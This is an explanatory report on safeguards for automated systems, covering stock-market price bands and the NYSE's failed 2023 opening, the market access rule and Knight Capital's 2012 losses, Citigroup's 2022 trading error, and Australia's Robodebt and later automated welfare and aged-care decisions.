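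The width of the band depends on the stock's tier. Tier 1 contains the S&P 500, the Russell 1000 and some heavily traded exchange-traded products, mostly ETFs. Its usual band is 5 percent on either side of the reference price. Tier 2 contains all other stocks, and those above $3 usually have a band of 10 percent.

If a large stock's trades have averaged $40 over the past five minutes, it can trade only between $38 and $42. A market order to sell, which in May 2010 might have executed at a one-cent stub quote, can now execute no lower than $38. If sellers keep coming until nobody is bidding $38 or more, the lowest asking price is $38 and the highest bid is, say, $37.90, too low for a legal trade. The stock is then in a limit state.

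Normal trading continues if, within 15 seconds, buyers take all the shares on offer at $38 or the sellers cancel their orders. Otherwise the exchange that lists the stock declares a five-minute pause on every exchange. Trading restarts with an auction, which gathers buy and sell orders to find a price that matches them. If the auction price is $36, that becomes the new reference price, and the bands become $34.20 and $37.80.

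The 15-second wait is meant to distinguish falls caused by a mistaken order or a brief shortage of buyers from falls caused by real bad news. The first kind should end within that time. If the fall lasts longer, trading pauses to give people time to work out what the stock is worth.

Under the rule, a stock could still lose a third of its value over an afternoon without a trading pause if it fell gradually, because the bands move with the five-minute average price. If that average falls from $40 to $39.60, the bands move to $37.62 and $41.58.

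The design left one awkward case, known as a straddle state. Suppose the highest bid is $37.50, below the minimum price, and the lowest asking price is $38.50, above it. Nobody can legally sell to the bidder, but the stock is not in a limit state because no seller is asking the minimum price. The listing exchange may declare a pause but does not have to, so the stock can stay in this state for a long time.

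### What the SEC's economists found

Moise and Flaherty (2017), two economists at the SEC, examined how often these events happened in *“Limit Up-Limit Down” Pilot Plan and Associated Events*. They compared four periods. The first was before June 2010 and included the flash crash, and the second was the period of the single-stock pause. The third and fourth were the two phases of limit up-limit down, with price bands only for tier 1 stocks in the third and for all stocks in the fourth. Because the first period had no common single-stock pause, they used it only to compare cancelled trades, their stand-in for erroneous ones.

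Large stocks (tier 1) had significantly fewer pauses a day under the bands than under the old rule. In the final period, tier 1 had a pause on only 18 percent of days and a limit state on 28 percent.

Small stocks did worse. Pauses in tier 2 became significantly more frequent in the final period than under the old rule, and some tier 2 stocks hit their bands on every day the economists examined. The economists also counted more than two million straddle states in tier 2 in under four months. Most ended within five minutes, but more than 4,000 lasted over half an hour.

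The effect on errors is harder to judge. Cancelled trades fell in both tiers in the third period, but tier 2 had no bands yet, so something else must have caused at least part of the drop. In the final period, when every stock had bands, cancellations were more common than under the old rule. Moise and Flaherty concluded that the data showed no overall reduction compared with the single-stock pause.

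There are two main reasons to be cautious about the evidence on cancelled trades and trading pauses. The trading data showed which trades an exchange had cancelled but not why, so some may not have been errors. The exchanges attributed most pauses to a "liquidity gap", roughly a shortage of orders, but each defined the term in its own way. However, prices tended to return to within the earlier bands after a pause, which also suggests that many pauses followed a temporary lack of buyers or sellers rather than real news.

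The exchanges reached a more favorable conclusion in their own assessment of May 2015. They found fewer multiple cancellation events, defined as six or more cancelled trades in one stock on one day. Both findings could be correct, because the exchanges counted a stock with six cancelled trades and a stock with 600 as one event each, while the economists counted every trade.

The SEC (2019) sided with the exchanges in its order making the plan permanent. It pointed out that Moise and Flaherty's data predated a 2016 repair to the reference price, so faulty reference prices might explain the extra pauses and cancellations. It also cited a December 2017 paper by Paul Hughes, John Ritter and Hao Zhang, other SEC economists, who found that the bands reduced extreme short-lived price swings compared with the old pause. According to the exchanges' own summary of that paper, the result depended on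 the method used.

The strongest evidence for the design is probably that more than 90 percent of limit states ended in under five seconds, so the 15-second wait kept most of these stocks from being paused. There is much weaker evidence that the bands reduced errors overall.

### Repairs after August 2015

On the morning of 24 August 2015, US share prices fell rapidly at the opening and the price bands triggered many trading pauses. Some stocks reopened only to pause again, partly because of how they reopened. If the listing exchange had not reopened a stock within ten minutes, other exchanges could start trading it again without an auction. With few orders, the first price could be far from what most investors would have paid. That price then became the reference price for the new band, and the stock could quickly reach the band's limit.

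The exchanges changed both the pause and the auction. According to the Federal Register in January 2017, a pause now lasts until the listing exchange has reopened the stock, even if that takes longer than ten minutes. If an auction does not produce a price within its permitted range, the exchange extends the auction and widens the range in steps. The exchanges made these changes in November 2017, more than two years after the trouble. By April 2019 they had not published a data analysis of the effects, although they said the plan had worked well in the volatile trading of February 2018.

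A second fix was for stocks that opened without a trade. The processors had been using the midpoint between the first buying and selling prices as the reference price. If a tier 1 stock had closed at $40 and the only quotes the next morning were $20 to buy and $50 to sell, the midpoint was $35. The bands were twice their usual width at the opening and ran from $31.50 to $38.50, so a trade at $40 was not allowed. The SEC approved a change to this rule in April 2016, and the number of pauses dropped significantly after it took effect.

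A third problem took longer to resolve. Because prices move most at the opening, the bands were twice as wide from 9:30 until 9:45, when they narrowed all at once. A tier 1 stock with a reference price of $40 could trade at $43 at 9:44 but not at 9:45, even if nothing about the company had changed. Over 21 percent of all limit states and pauses came between 9:45 and 9:50.

A group of investment and trading firms told the SEC that this narrowing had made it harder for prices to recover on 24 August. SIFMA, a trade body for brokers and investment firms, cited the same day as evidence that the bands had limited panic selling. The bands may have helped while prices were falling and then hindered the recovery a few minutes later.

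The 2019 order removed the double-width bands at the opening for all stocks. The exchanges calculated that this could raise the number of stocks hitting a limit state at the opening from 1.3 to 5.5 a day, but they expected traders to prevent most of this increase by adjusting their quotes. The SEC accepted that nobody could test this in advance and asked the exchanges to report on what happened.

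Thirteen years after the crash, the exchanges were still trying to change the rules for the funds it hit hardest. An ETF qualified for tier 1 only if it traded more than $2 million a day on average, according to State Street's *SEC Amendment 23 to NMS Plan to Address Extraordinary Market Volatility*, a comment letter from a group of market firms. Some funds moved between tiers every January and July as their trading rose or fell. In late 2023 the exchanges proposed putting all exchange-traded products in tier 1 except those based on a single stock. The SEC (2024) was still considering the plan the following February.

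### The failed opening of January 2023

Limit up-limit down depends on a sensible first price, which normally comes from the listing exchange's opening auction. On 24 January 2023, the New York Stock Exchange failed to hold that auction for 2,824 of its 3,421 listed securities. The SEC's *Order Instituting Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2026) traced the failure to maintenance the night before. Staff had started the backup trading system, but when they tried to turn it off, they sent the shutdown commands to the primary system, which was already off. An automatic check of the backup failed at about 11 p.m., but staff blamed unfinished maintenance and marked the check as resolved.

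When the primary system started after midnight, the backup was also running. The backup sent out quotes with a price and quantity of zero for the 2,824 securities. The primary system's software treated any published quote as evidence that the opening auction had already happened. Staff discovered the running backup and shut it down at 1:48 a.m., but they did not know about the zero quotes, which remained in another system that fed data to the primary one. At 9:30 the exchange went straight into ordinary trading.

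Orders meant only for the auction were cancelled automatically, and the remaining orders traded against each other at whatever prices those orders allowed. The first trade in 84 stocks was far from the price elsewhere in the market. BNN Bloomberg's *NYSE fined $9 million by SEC over glitch that disrupted stock market* (2026) reported that 81 of those stocks fell by more than 10 percent.

Those first trades then set the bands. If a stock worth $100 first traded at $85, its bands ran from $80.75 to $89.25, so nobody could legally buy it for $100, and a pause was bound to follow. The bands enforced the wrong prices for a short time, but the pauses led to auctions that helped to correct them, and the exchange's dealers reopened the paused stocks successfully.

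Some trades also took place before any bands arrived, according to an exchange statement quoted in Fox Business' *NYSE stock trading glitch was ‘manual’ error* (2023). The first trade of the day has no earlier trade that day to base a band on, so the auction is its main protection. Without the auction, the exchange had to cancel trades, as in 2010. It said that 4,341 trades in 251 stocks should be cancelled, according to ABC 17 News' *New York Stock Exchange blames ‘manual error’ for trading glitch*. That was about a fifth as many trades as in the flash crash, in three-quarters as many securities.

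At 9:48 the exchange announced that all its systems were working. Two minutes later it told the SEC that one client's quotes had caused the pauses. Its staff discovered the missing auctions at about 10:09. They monitored whether each stock was open for trading but had no procedure for checking whether an auction had opened it. An SEC regulation adopted in 2014 already required exchanges to monitor such systems. In March 2026 the exchange agreed to pay $9 million to settle the case, without admitting or denying the SEC's findings.

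## Why did the market access rule not stop Knight Capital's losses?

The market access rule called for automatic checks that could have cut off Knight's faulty orders, but Knight had not built them. Its staff had reviewed the firm's controls around the time the rule took effect and concluded they were good enough. The SEC had written the rule mainly to stop customers from sending unchecked orders to exchanges under a broker's name, and it expected many other brokers to have little to change.

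### Naked access

Only brokers can be members of a US stock exchange, so other investors have to trade through a broker. A broker's orders carry its identifier, and the broker is legally responsible for every trade made under it. During the 2000s, brokers increasingly let hedge funds and other large customers send orders electronically under the broker's identifier. Some of these orders passed through the broker's computers, while others went straight to the exchange, an arrangement called sponsored access. Sponsored access was known as "unfiltered" or "naked" if nobody checked the orders first.

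Customers wanted to skip the checks because saving a fraction of a second gave high-frequency traders an advantage, as the SEC's chairman, Mary Schapiro, explained in January 2010. Brokers benefited too, because exchanges give discounts to members that trade a lot, and customers' orders counted towards the broker's total.

In return, the broker took on the risk of being liable for trades it did not know were happening if a customer's program malfunctioned. Some brokers simply accepted a customer's assurance that it had its own controls. In the SEC's announcement of the proposed rule, Schapiro compared this to giving the car keys to a friend without a licence and letting him drive alone.

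Nobody knew exactly how common naked access was. The research firm Aite Group put it at 38 percent of daily US share trading. Lime Brokerage, a broker that supported tighter rules, told the SEC that estimates ranged from 10 to 38 percent.

### What Rule 15c3-5 requires

The rule ended naked access by requiring brokers to check orders automatically before they reach an exchange. It covers a broker's own trading as well as its customers'.

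A broker must set a credit limit for each customer and a capital limit for itself. Orders count toward these limits as soon as the broker sends them. If a customer with a $1 million limit has $900,000 of orders waiting to trade, the broker must reject a new order for $200,000. The SEC relaxed this slightly in the final version because some trading strategies send many orders and complete few of them. A broker may count waiting orders at less than full value if it has a sound model of how many will trade.

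The broker must also reject orders that look like mistakes because their price or size is abnormal or because they seem to repeat earlier orders. The check can apply to single orders or to a batch sent over a short period. The SEC gave the example of a trader who means to buy 2,000 shares at $2 but types 2 shares at $2,000. Other checks cover legal restrictions, such as trading halts and stocks that a customer may not trade.

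The broker must directly and exclusively manage these controls, so it can no longer rely on a customer's promise. It can leave certain checks to a customer only if that customer is itself a registered broker and better placed to do them. The broker must describe its controls in writing and review them at least once a year, and its chief executive must certify annually that they comply with the rule.

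Almost every requirement in the rule includes the words "reasonably designed". The SEC did not specify the size of any limit or the method of any check, because a firm serving small investors needs different limits and checks from a firm serving high-frequency traders.

### The errors behind the rule

The SEC described four trading errors when it proposed the market access rule in January 2010. In December 2005 a trader at Mizuho Securities in Japan meant to sell one share for 610,000 yen but offered 610,000 shares at one yen each. The exchange's rules did not allow the firm to cancel the trade. On 30 September 2008 mistaken orders from one firm briefly pushed Google's shares down by 93 percent, and Nasdaq had to cancel trades and adjust the closing price. In September 2009 Southwest Securities announced a $6.3 million quarterly loss because another broker trading through it had far exceeded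 its credit limits. The exchange had sent alerts, but the trading went on for the rest of the day. On 4 January 2010 erroneous trades drove shares of the chip designer Rambus down by about 35 percent.

The rule was therefore partly a response to failure, though not to a disaster. The SEC used the four errors as evidence that something much worse could happen, and wrote that it "must be proactive". It feared a runaway program at a customer with naked access, but had no example of one that had disrupted the whole market. When it adopted the rule in November, after the flash crash, it also cited two recent order-entry errors, in the shares of the Washington Post Company and Progress Energy, that had set off the new single-stock pauses.

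The four errors are not especially good examples of the risks of naked access. Mizuho's was a typing mistake by the broker's own trader. Southwest had controls, but they were too slow. The errors were better evidence for a rule covering every order than for a ban on naked access, and the SEC wrote the broader rule. The Chicago Board Options Exchange had questioned the need to go beyond naked access. The SEC replied that computer malfunctions and human errors could happen whenever a broker traded, for itself or for others.

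The SEC was right about that, but it also thought that brokers who traded for themselves or handled customers' orders in the traditional way would often have adequate controls already. At the meeting that adopted the rule, Commissioner Kathleen Casey called it a response to the "discrete risks" of sponsored access. In 2011, a broker that didn't offer sponsored access could easily have thought the rule was about other firms.

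### What happened on 1 August 2012

Knight and its customers accounted for about a tenth of trading in US-listed shares. The New York exchange was due to open a trading programme for small investors' orders on 1 August, and Knight wrote new code for its order router so that its customers could take part.

The new code was meant to replace Power Peg, an old function that Knight had stopped using in 2003 but had left on its servers. The programmers also reused a flag, a yes-or-no setting attached to an order, that had once switched Power Peg on. An order with the flag set to "yes" would now activate the new code on any server that had it.

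The router split a customer's order into smaller ones and sent them out until it had filled the whole order. For an order of 1,000 shares, it might send ten orders of 100 and stop. Power Peg originally kept count of the shares traded. In 2005 Knight moved the counting to an earlier point in the router's code, so Power Peg no longer stopped when an order was filled. Knight did not retest Power Peg after the change.

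Starting on 27 July, Knight installed the new code on the router's eight servers in stages, but a technician missed one of them. Nobody checked the work, and Knight had no written procedure that required a check.

Between about 8:01 a.m. and the market's opening at 9:30 on 1 August, an internal system sent a group of Knight's staff 97 emails that named the router and the error "Power Peg disabled". The missed server had caused the emails, so someone who looked into them could have found the fault before the market opened. But Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally did not read them when they arrived.

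When trading began, flagged orders that reached the eighth server activated Power Peg, which kept sending small orders long after the customers' orders were complete. Knight made about four million trades in 45 minutes. It ended up with about $3.5 billion of unwanted shares in 80 stocks and had sold about $3.15 billion of shares it did not own in another 74. In 37 stocks, Knight's trades made up more than half of the volume and the price moved by more than 10 percent.

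Senior staff saw the positions building up at the opening but could not quickly tell where the positions came from. The technology team looked for the cause while the router was still connected to the market. At one point the team removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working correctly. Those servers still had the old Power Peg code, so flagged orders that reached them now triggered it too.

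The SEC noted that Knight needed clear guidance on when to disconnect a malfunctioning system, which suggests that a kill switch alone would not have been enough. Someone also needed the authority to use it before anyone understood the fault.

### What the rule required and what Knight had

The SEC found that Knight had broken the rule in six ways.

| What the rule required | What Knight had |
|---|---|
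| Checks to reject erroneous and duplicate orders | Checks on orders entering the router, but not enough on those leaving it |
| Automatic rejection of orders above a capital limit for the whole firm | Limits for some accounts and trading groups, with no automatic link to a firm-wide limit |
| A system of controls that manages the risks of market access | No second check of the router's new code, no retest of old code, and no procedures for responding to an incident |
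| A written description of the controls | An incomplete and partly inaccurate document, still missing one trading desk until July 2012 |
| Regular review of how well the controls work | Reviews that never considered a malfunction in the router |
| The chief executive's certificate that the controls comply | A certificate that Knight had "processes" to comply |

Knight had a position limit and a monitoring tool, but neither stopped the unwanted trades. The trades collected in an account with a $2 million limit, but nothing happened when the account exceeded it, and the positions eventually grew to more than 3,000 times that limit. The main monitoring tool showed each account's position but not its limit, so the person watching had to remember the limits. It also fell behind when trading was heavy, and its reports on 1 August were inaccurate.

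Knight limited the prices of its orders to within 9.5 percent of the best price in the market. That limit did not cover orders that arrived before the opening and were meant for the opening auction, as the 212 customer orders were. Even for other orders, it would not have stopped a router from sending millions of orders at ordinary prices.

A firm-wide capital limit would probably have helped most once the router had started. If the unwanted positions grew at a steady rate, they increased by roughly $150 million a minute. A $500 million limit on them would have stopped the router in under four minutes, and a proportional loss would have been about $35 million instead of $460 million. Knight could evidently build something similar, because one of its trading groups already had strategies that shut down automatically when they lost too much.

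The SEC put more emphasis on prevention. It wrote that either a simple double-check of the new code or a procedure for dealing with the emails could have prevented the whole event. The double-check would not have caught a different kind of fault, though.

### Why Knight thought it complied

Knight's compliance department began its assessment before July 2011, in discussions with the business and technology staff. They mostly listed Knight's existing controls and confirmed that these worked as intended. They did not ask what would happen if the router itself malfunctioned. Because this approach could not reveal missing controls, the assessment was almost certain to reach a favorable conclusion.

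The later reviews had the same weakness, and staff disagreed about whether the reviews were supposed to evaluate the controls or just confirm that they existed. When the chief executive signed the certificate in March 2012, he did not notice that it referred to "processes" instead of compliance. He and the eight senior employees who had signed similar statements for him believed that they were certifying compliance, so correct wording would not have made the certificate any more accurate.

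Knight had also had a warning in October 2011, when it used test data for a weekend disaster recovery exercise. On the Monday morning, one of its trading desks kept using that data to produce automatic price quotes, which cost the firm nearly $7.5 million. Knight then limited the system to market hours, made it stop quoting after a trade, and added the test data to a checklist. These safeguards were specific to that failure. The SEC criticised Knight for not asking whether it could stop erroneous orders from any system, whatever the cause. Asking that would have led Knight towards the missing capital limit about ten months before the losses.

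### Whether the rule was too vague

Some firms had complained about the rule's wording before the SEC adopted it. The rule called for finer credit limits for particular industries or stocks only "where appropriate", and Deutsche Bank feared that a broker might break the rule by not setting them. The New York exchange asked the SEC to drop or clarify the requirement on duplicate orders because brokers would struggle to decide which orders were duplicates. An investor may send the same order twice on purpose. But commenters generally supported the "reasonably designed" standard itself, and the American Bar Association worried that stricter uniform rules would burden small brokers.

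The SEC kept the flexible wording. It explained that a check for duplicate orders could be looser for a high-frequency trader than for an individual investor, but left the details to each broker.

Knight's case gives the critics some support. The rule did not mention order routers, unused code or installation procedures. Brokers learned from the SEC's penalty against Knight that a reasonable system should cover them. *Knight Capital Settles Rule 15c3-5 Violations with SEC*, a note by the law firm WilmerHale, advised other brokers to compare their controls with the SEC's allegations, even though the order was specific to Knight's facts. If brokers have to wait for another firm's accident to learn what the rule requires, parts of it will take effect in practice only after its compliance date.

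The rule plainly required brokers to reject orders that exceeded a preset total capital limit for the firm, so vagueness does not explain why Knight still had no such control eight months after the extended deadline. A more detailed rule could have listed more safeguards, but to cover this failure, regulators would have had to anticipate old code remaining on one of eight servers.

Knight agreed to pay $12 million without admitting or denying the findings. The SEC (2013) described the case as its first enforcement action under the market access rule. The penalty was under 3 percent of what Knight had lost, so the threat of a fine can have given the firm little extra reason to avoid such an accident. The SEC also required Knight to hire an independent consultant to review its software development, its capital limits and its response to incidents. By then Knight had merged with another trading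 firm, GETCO.

The SEC had meanwhile become concerned about exchanges. Its order against Knight cited cases it had brought since 2011 against Nasdaq, the New York exchange and a smaller exchange, EDGX, over weak systems or procedures. In 2014 it adopted Regulation SCI (Systems Compliance and Integrity), which covers exchanges and other central parts of the market but not ordinary brokers' order systems. The regulation was already in force when the New York exchange failed to hold its opening auctions in 2023. The market access rule remained the main protection for routers like Knight's.

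### Citigroup's overridden warnings

Knight lacked automatic limits, but Citigroup's London trading business had many of them, along with hundreds of warnings, and still sold $1.4 billion of shares by mistake in May 2022. UK rules similar in purpose to the market access rule already required the business to have trading limits and prevent erroneous orders.

On 2 May, a bank holiday in Britain, a trader meant to sell a basket of shares worth $58 million. The order form had one field for the value of the basket and another for the number of units of a share index. The trader typed the value into the units field and created an order to sell $444 billion of shares in 349 companies.

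At 8:56 a.m. a pop-up showed 711 warnings, but only the first 18 lines were visible without scrolling. The Prudential Regulation Authority, the part of the Bank of England that supervises large banks and investment firms, reported in its *Final Notice* (2024) that 65 of the warnings were hard blocks, which a trader cannot override. The other 646 were soft blocks, and the trader overrode them all at once without having to read them.

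The hard blocks removed $248 billion from the basket. A second pop-up then showed the total value of what was left as a single figure, about $196 billion. This was more than 3,000 times too large, but the trader clicked "OK". The poor design of the first pop-up therefore explains only part of the failure.

Further controls blocked another $7 billion, and the remaining $189 billion went to an algorithm to be sold gradually over the day. As the algorithm sold, automatic controls suspended 242 orders worth $163 billion. The trader noticed the mistake and cancelled everything at 9:10. By then, an index of European shares outside Britain had fallen by just over 4 percent at its lowest, and Citigroup lost $48 million, according to the *Final Notice* (2024) from the Financial Conduct Authority, which regulates Britain's financial markets.

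The people who were supposed to catch such errors did not. The team that normally watched these trades was away, and the desk covering for it did not react to 284 alerts about large orders. Another team's system filtered out 226 of 234 alerts about suspended orders. That team emailed the covering desk about the other eight at 9:31, about 20 minutes after the trader had cancelled, got no reply, and followed up four hours later.

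Most of Citigroup's protection came from controls that acted without anyone's approval. They kept the sales to about 0.3 percent of the mistaken order, and the slow algorithm gave the trader time to notice the mistake. The controls that relied on someone reading a message did almost nothing, much like Knight's 97 emails. Soft warnings are useful because a trader sometimes has a good reason to exceed a limit, but people learn to dismiss a warning that appears on many legitimate orders.

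The automatic controls also had gaps. London had no hard block on the total value of a basket, although Citigroup's equivalent desk in New York had used one since May 2013. The hard limit for a single stock was $2 billion, which Citigroup cut to $250 million after the error. The firm had loosened another control when markets became volatile at the start of the Covid-19 pandemic and had never reviewed it. It tested each system separately, so nobody had followed a bad order from the trader's screen to the exchange. Knight's assessment had a similar weakness, because confirming that each control works does not show whether an error can pass between them.

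The two regulators fined Citigroup a total of about £61.6 million in May 2024. 11KBW (2024), the chambers of a barrister who had advised the Prudential Regulation Authority, described the authority's fine as its first enforcement action under its algorithmic trading rules. The authority considered the failures worse because it and Citigroup's own auditors had repeatedly criticised the firm's trading controls since 2018. Citigroup had fixed most of the problems its auditors found and planned to fix the rest by the end of 2025.

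## What safeguards did Australia add after Robodebt?

Australia stopped the practice that made Robodebt unlawful, paid people back and repaired its system of appeals. In July 2023 a Royal Commission, a public inquiry with strong legal powers, recommended two broader safeguards: a legal framework for automated decisions across the national government and a body to audit them. By early November 2026 the government had accepted both ideas but had not put either in place or published a draft law. It had also introduced new automated systems, including one for aged care whose results assessors could not override.

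### How income averaging produced false debts

Robodebt was the popular name for a scheme that ran from 2015 to 2019 to find people who had been overpaid welfare. Computers compared the tax office's record of a person's earnings over a whole year with what the person had told Centrelink, the agency that pays benefits, they earned in each fortnight on benefits. If the records did not match, Centrelink asked the person to explain. If the person did not send evidence such as payslips, the system divided the year's earnings evenly across the fortnights and treated the average as the person's actual income for each fortnight.

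Australian benefits depend on what a person earns in each fortnight, so averaging a year's income across all fortnights could give badly wrong results. Suppose someone earns $2,000 a fortnight (all sums are in Australian dollars) for half the year, then loses the job and spends 13 fortnights on benefits with no earnings. Averaging the year's total of $26,000 gives $1,000 for every fortnight. Under a simplified test, the benefit falls by 50 cents for each dollar of fortnightly income above $150. The person earned nothing while on benefits and owes nothing, but an income of $1,000 would have reduced the benefit by $425. The system therefore calculates a debt of $425 a fortnight, or $5,525 in all.

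The debt appears because averaging moves wages from the months before the claim into the months on benefits. Averaging could also err in the other direction. Someone on benefits all year who earns $300 and nothing in alternate fortnights should lose $75 in benefits in each fortnight with wages, or $975 over the year. Averaging their earnings to $150 a fortnight produces no reduction. The method is reliable only for people with steady earnings, and the departments already held data showing that many of their clients' earnings were not steady.

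Robodebt raised 794,000 false debts against 526,000 people, according to Carney (2026) in *Access to Welfare Justice after the Robodebt Royal Commission*. Terry Carney, an emeritus professor of law, had ruled against the scheme as a part-time member of the tribunal that heard welfare appeals.

### The controls that failed

Several safeguards were already in place when Robodebt began, the earliest of which was legal advice. The Royal Commission found that government lawyers had warned in late 2014 that averaging did not fit social security law. The government went ahead with the scheme in 2015 without changing the law.

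The burden of proof should also have protected people, because an agency that claims a debt normally has to prove it. Under Robodebt, the recipient had to disprove it. The person in the example would have needed payslips from a job that might have ended years earlier. Carney lists this reversal and the lack of real evidence behind the debts among the reasons the scheme was unlawful.

Human checking largely disappeared when the government moved the scheme online in 2016. The Commission called the removal of the human element "a key factor in the harm it did", as quoted in CDOTrends' *The Robodebt Scandal*. The software followed its instructions exactly, so a test of whether it worked as designed would have found nothing wrong. The rule itself was wrong, and the system would keep applying it until somebody rewrote it.

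Appeals corrected individual decisions but not the method. In 2017 Carney and other tribunal members ruled that averaged income alone could not prove a debt. The department accepted the rulings in those cases without appealing to a higher level of the tribunal, and kept averaging. The lower level did not publish its decisions, so others with the same problem had no way to know that someone had won. By then newspapers had been reporting wrong debts for months.

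In November 2019 the government stopped raising debts based on averaged income alone. On 27 November a Federal Court order in a test case described such a debt as legally irrational, meaning that the decision-maker had nothing that could support it. The safeguard came about five years after the first legal warning and more than two years after the first tribunal rulings. The scheme had already harmed people by the time of those rulings, but the government could have acted on the legal warning before anyone was harmed.

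The government promised refunds in 2020 and settled a class action that November, the day before the trial. Carney puts the debts repaid or written off at $1.751 billion, or about $2,200 per debt. A further settlement in 2025 cost $548.5 million and took the total to $2.4 billion. Edward Santow and Sarah Sacher wrote in a 2026 article for the University of Technology Sydney that the scheme also caused severe anxiety and in some cases contributed to self-harm.

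### What the Royal Commission recommended

The new government elected in 2022 set up the Royal Commission under Catherine Holmes, a former chief justice of Queensland. In its report of 7 July 2023, the commission made 57 recommendations, two of which dealt directly with automation.

Recommendation 17.1 was that the government consider a consistent legal framework for automation in its services. Under it, people affected by automated decisions should have a clear path to review, departmental websites should explain the process in plain language, and agencies should release their business rules and algorithms so that independent experts can examine them. Recommendation 17.2 concerned a new or expanded body with the power to monitor and audit automated decisions, including their technical quality and fairness, according to iTnews' *Robodebt report calls for automated decision-making review body*.

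Publishing the rules would probably have helped most against Robodebt. Anyone who saw that the system divided annual pay by 26 could have worked out the example above. An audit would have found the errors too. Even if only a tenth of the early debts had been wrong, a proper check of 50 random debts would have had a better than 99 percent chance of finding at least one error. But officials had already received legal warnings and carried on, so an auditor would also have needed the power to publish its findings or stop the system. The recommendation covers monitoring and auditing but does not mention a power to halt a system, which is the main thing a stock exchange's circuit breaker provides.

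The scheme was already unlawful without a framework, but a framework would have exposed the problem earlier and given people an easier way to challenge it.

In its response later in 2023, the government accepted or agreed in principle to all 56 recommendations listed. For the framework and the audit body, it agreed only to consider them. iTnews' *Gov considers automated decision-making laws* reported the government's view that a framework could be clear and transparent while keeping the "speed, cost and efficiency benefits" of automation. Later critics often said the Commission had recommended legislation outright, which slightly overstates what it wrote.

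### Repairs to appeals and advice

The government moved faster on other recommendations. In October 2024 a new Administrative Review Tribunal replaced the old one, with a senior panel that can give guidance on issues affecting many cases. This change responds to a weakness that let the department lose individual appeals and continue as before. The government also changed its policies on debts and legal services, and strengthened the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about national agencies. In March 2025 the Ombudsman's office updated its guide to automated decisions, which gives agencies practical advice but does not bind them.

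Carney concludes that people again have adequate ways to correct individual errors caused by automation. He thinks the reforms offer some promising but untested ways to deal with large-scale harm, and do little about the deeper causes, such as the imbalance of power between a department and the people it pays. His caution seems justified, because the new tribunal still reviews a decision only if somebody appeals. People who don't know that software made the decision, or who give up and pay the debt, never reach the tribunal.

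The news site BTW Media reported that the government's March 2026 progress report still listed the framework and the audit work as ongoing. The site added that a reform marked "implemented" has met the government's definition of completion, which is not independent evidence that the reform would catch another unlawful rule.

### A consultation without a proposal

Sixteen months after the Royal Commission reported, the Attorney-General's Department asked the public what a framework should contain. The consultation ran from 13 November 2024 to 15 January 2025. Officials spoke with 46 individuals and organisations and received more than 40 submissions, according to the department's *Automated Decision-Making Reform* (2024). In August 2025 the department published a summary, but no proposal, and said it would use the feedback in its work on recommendation 17.1.

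Agencies could automate decisions in the meantime because Parliament had been authorising it one law at a time. Brennan, Sacher and Santow (2026) told a Senate committee in *Inquiry into the National Disability Insurance Scheme Amendment* that 46 provisions in Australian legislation allowed a computer to make administrative decisions by 2024. Many of these provisions had no safeguards of their own. The government had appointed Santow, a former human rights commissioner, to an advisory board on changes to the welfare system after the Royal Commission.

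Most agencies did not tell the public what they were automating. In January 2026 the information commissioner's office published a review of the websites of 23 agencies with legal authority to use automated decisions. Only four disclosed that they used them, nine mentioned the subject without confirming use, and none published a policy on how it used the technology. The government could have improved this without a new law by telling each agency to publish a page on its use of automated decisions.

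The Targeted Compliance Framework, a second welfare system, showed why such checks mattered. It automatically suspends or cancels payments to jobseekers who do not meet their obligations. The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Automation in the Targeted Compliance Framework* examined why the department running the system had not updated the software to reflect a change in the law that the department itself had developed. The system had cancelled 45 people's payments. The department paused these cancellations in September 2024, and the Ombudsman reported in August 2025 that they had been unlawful.

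The fault affected very few people compared with Robodebt, partly because the department stopped the system when it found the problem. *Compliance tech automated unlawful payment cancellations* reported that the minister, Amanda Rishworth, said the agencies had accepted all seven of the Ombudsman's recommendations. In October 2026 the department announced that some of the most severe penalties would resume within days, with changes to the software and better training for staff. *‘Flawed and dangerous’ welfare compliance reboot* (Brookes, 2026) reported welfare advocates' objection that the department had not shown how it had fixed the unlawful decisions.

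### The aged-care tool that assessors could not override

The most serious dispute since Robodebt concerns the Integrated Assessment Tool, which helps decide how much government-funded care older people receive at home. An assessor visits or calls and records the person's health, mobility and circumstances, but the software in effect settles the decision. One algorithm converts the answers into a funding level and another sets the person's priority. The ANAO, Australia's national audit office, describes the tool as rules-based, meaning it applies fixed rules to the answers.

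The health department introduced the tool in 2024 and made it mandatory in November 2025. Early guidance had promised that assessors could override results they thought were wrong, but the department removed that function before the tool went live, according to Liao's *Aged care assessment tool gets an escalation pathway*. A Senate inquiry heard that the decision came before the May 2024 budget, The Medical Republic's *What are human assessors good for* reported. That would mean the government gave up a human safeguard within ten months of the Royal Commission's report.

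The department defended the algorithm by arguing that a standard method shares out limited aged care money more consistently and fairly than the separate judgements of many assessors. The aged care minister, Sam Rae, told Parliament in February 2026 that the algorithm "does not replace assessor input", because it relies on what assessors record (Egan, 2026, *Aged Care Minister responds to concerns over Integrated Assessment Tool algorithm*). Two assessors may well disagree about the same person, and the more generous one is not necessarily right.

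That argument supports a standard starting point better than it supports a ban on overrides. The department could have let assessors depart from a result if they gave written reasons, and then checked how often they did so and why. A later change let assessors alter their entries in complex cases, but the algorithm still determined the result. This may tempt assessors who disagree with a result to change their answers until they get a better one, which would make the records less accurate.

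Liao counts 989 requests for review since the tool became mandatory, compared with 170 in the whole of the previous financial year. By early June 2026 the department had finished 606 of them. It had upheld 92 decisions and changed or cancelled 132, which is 59 percent of those 224 decisions. Another 215 people had withdrawn their requests, and the department found that 102 requests had no legal standing.

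That does not mean the tool is wrong in 59 percent of cases, because people with a strong complaint are the most likely to ask for a review. Assessors had carried out more than 200,000 assessments in the previous year. But many older people who receive too little care may not know they can complain, or may be too ill to do so. Estimating the error rate would require experts to reassess a random sample of people, including those who never complained.

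The Ombudsman's report of 26 October 2026 found that the department had run the system unreasonably, but the investigation did not test whether the results were clinically correct. According to EconoTimes' *Commonwealth Ombudsman Urges Human Override for Aged-Care Decisions* (2026), the main findings were that the law gave assessors no authority to replace a result and that public information did not adequately explain how the answers led to it. The department pointed to 22,000 trials of the tool's questions in 2023, but the Ombudsman, Iain Anderson, replied that these had involved earlier versions of the tool and earlier legislation. He also wrote that the department "did not, and may still not, understand key components" of its own legal framework, as quoted in Orange City Life's *Watchdog urges human touch to veto aged care decisions*.

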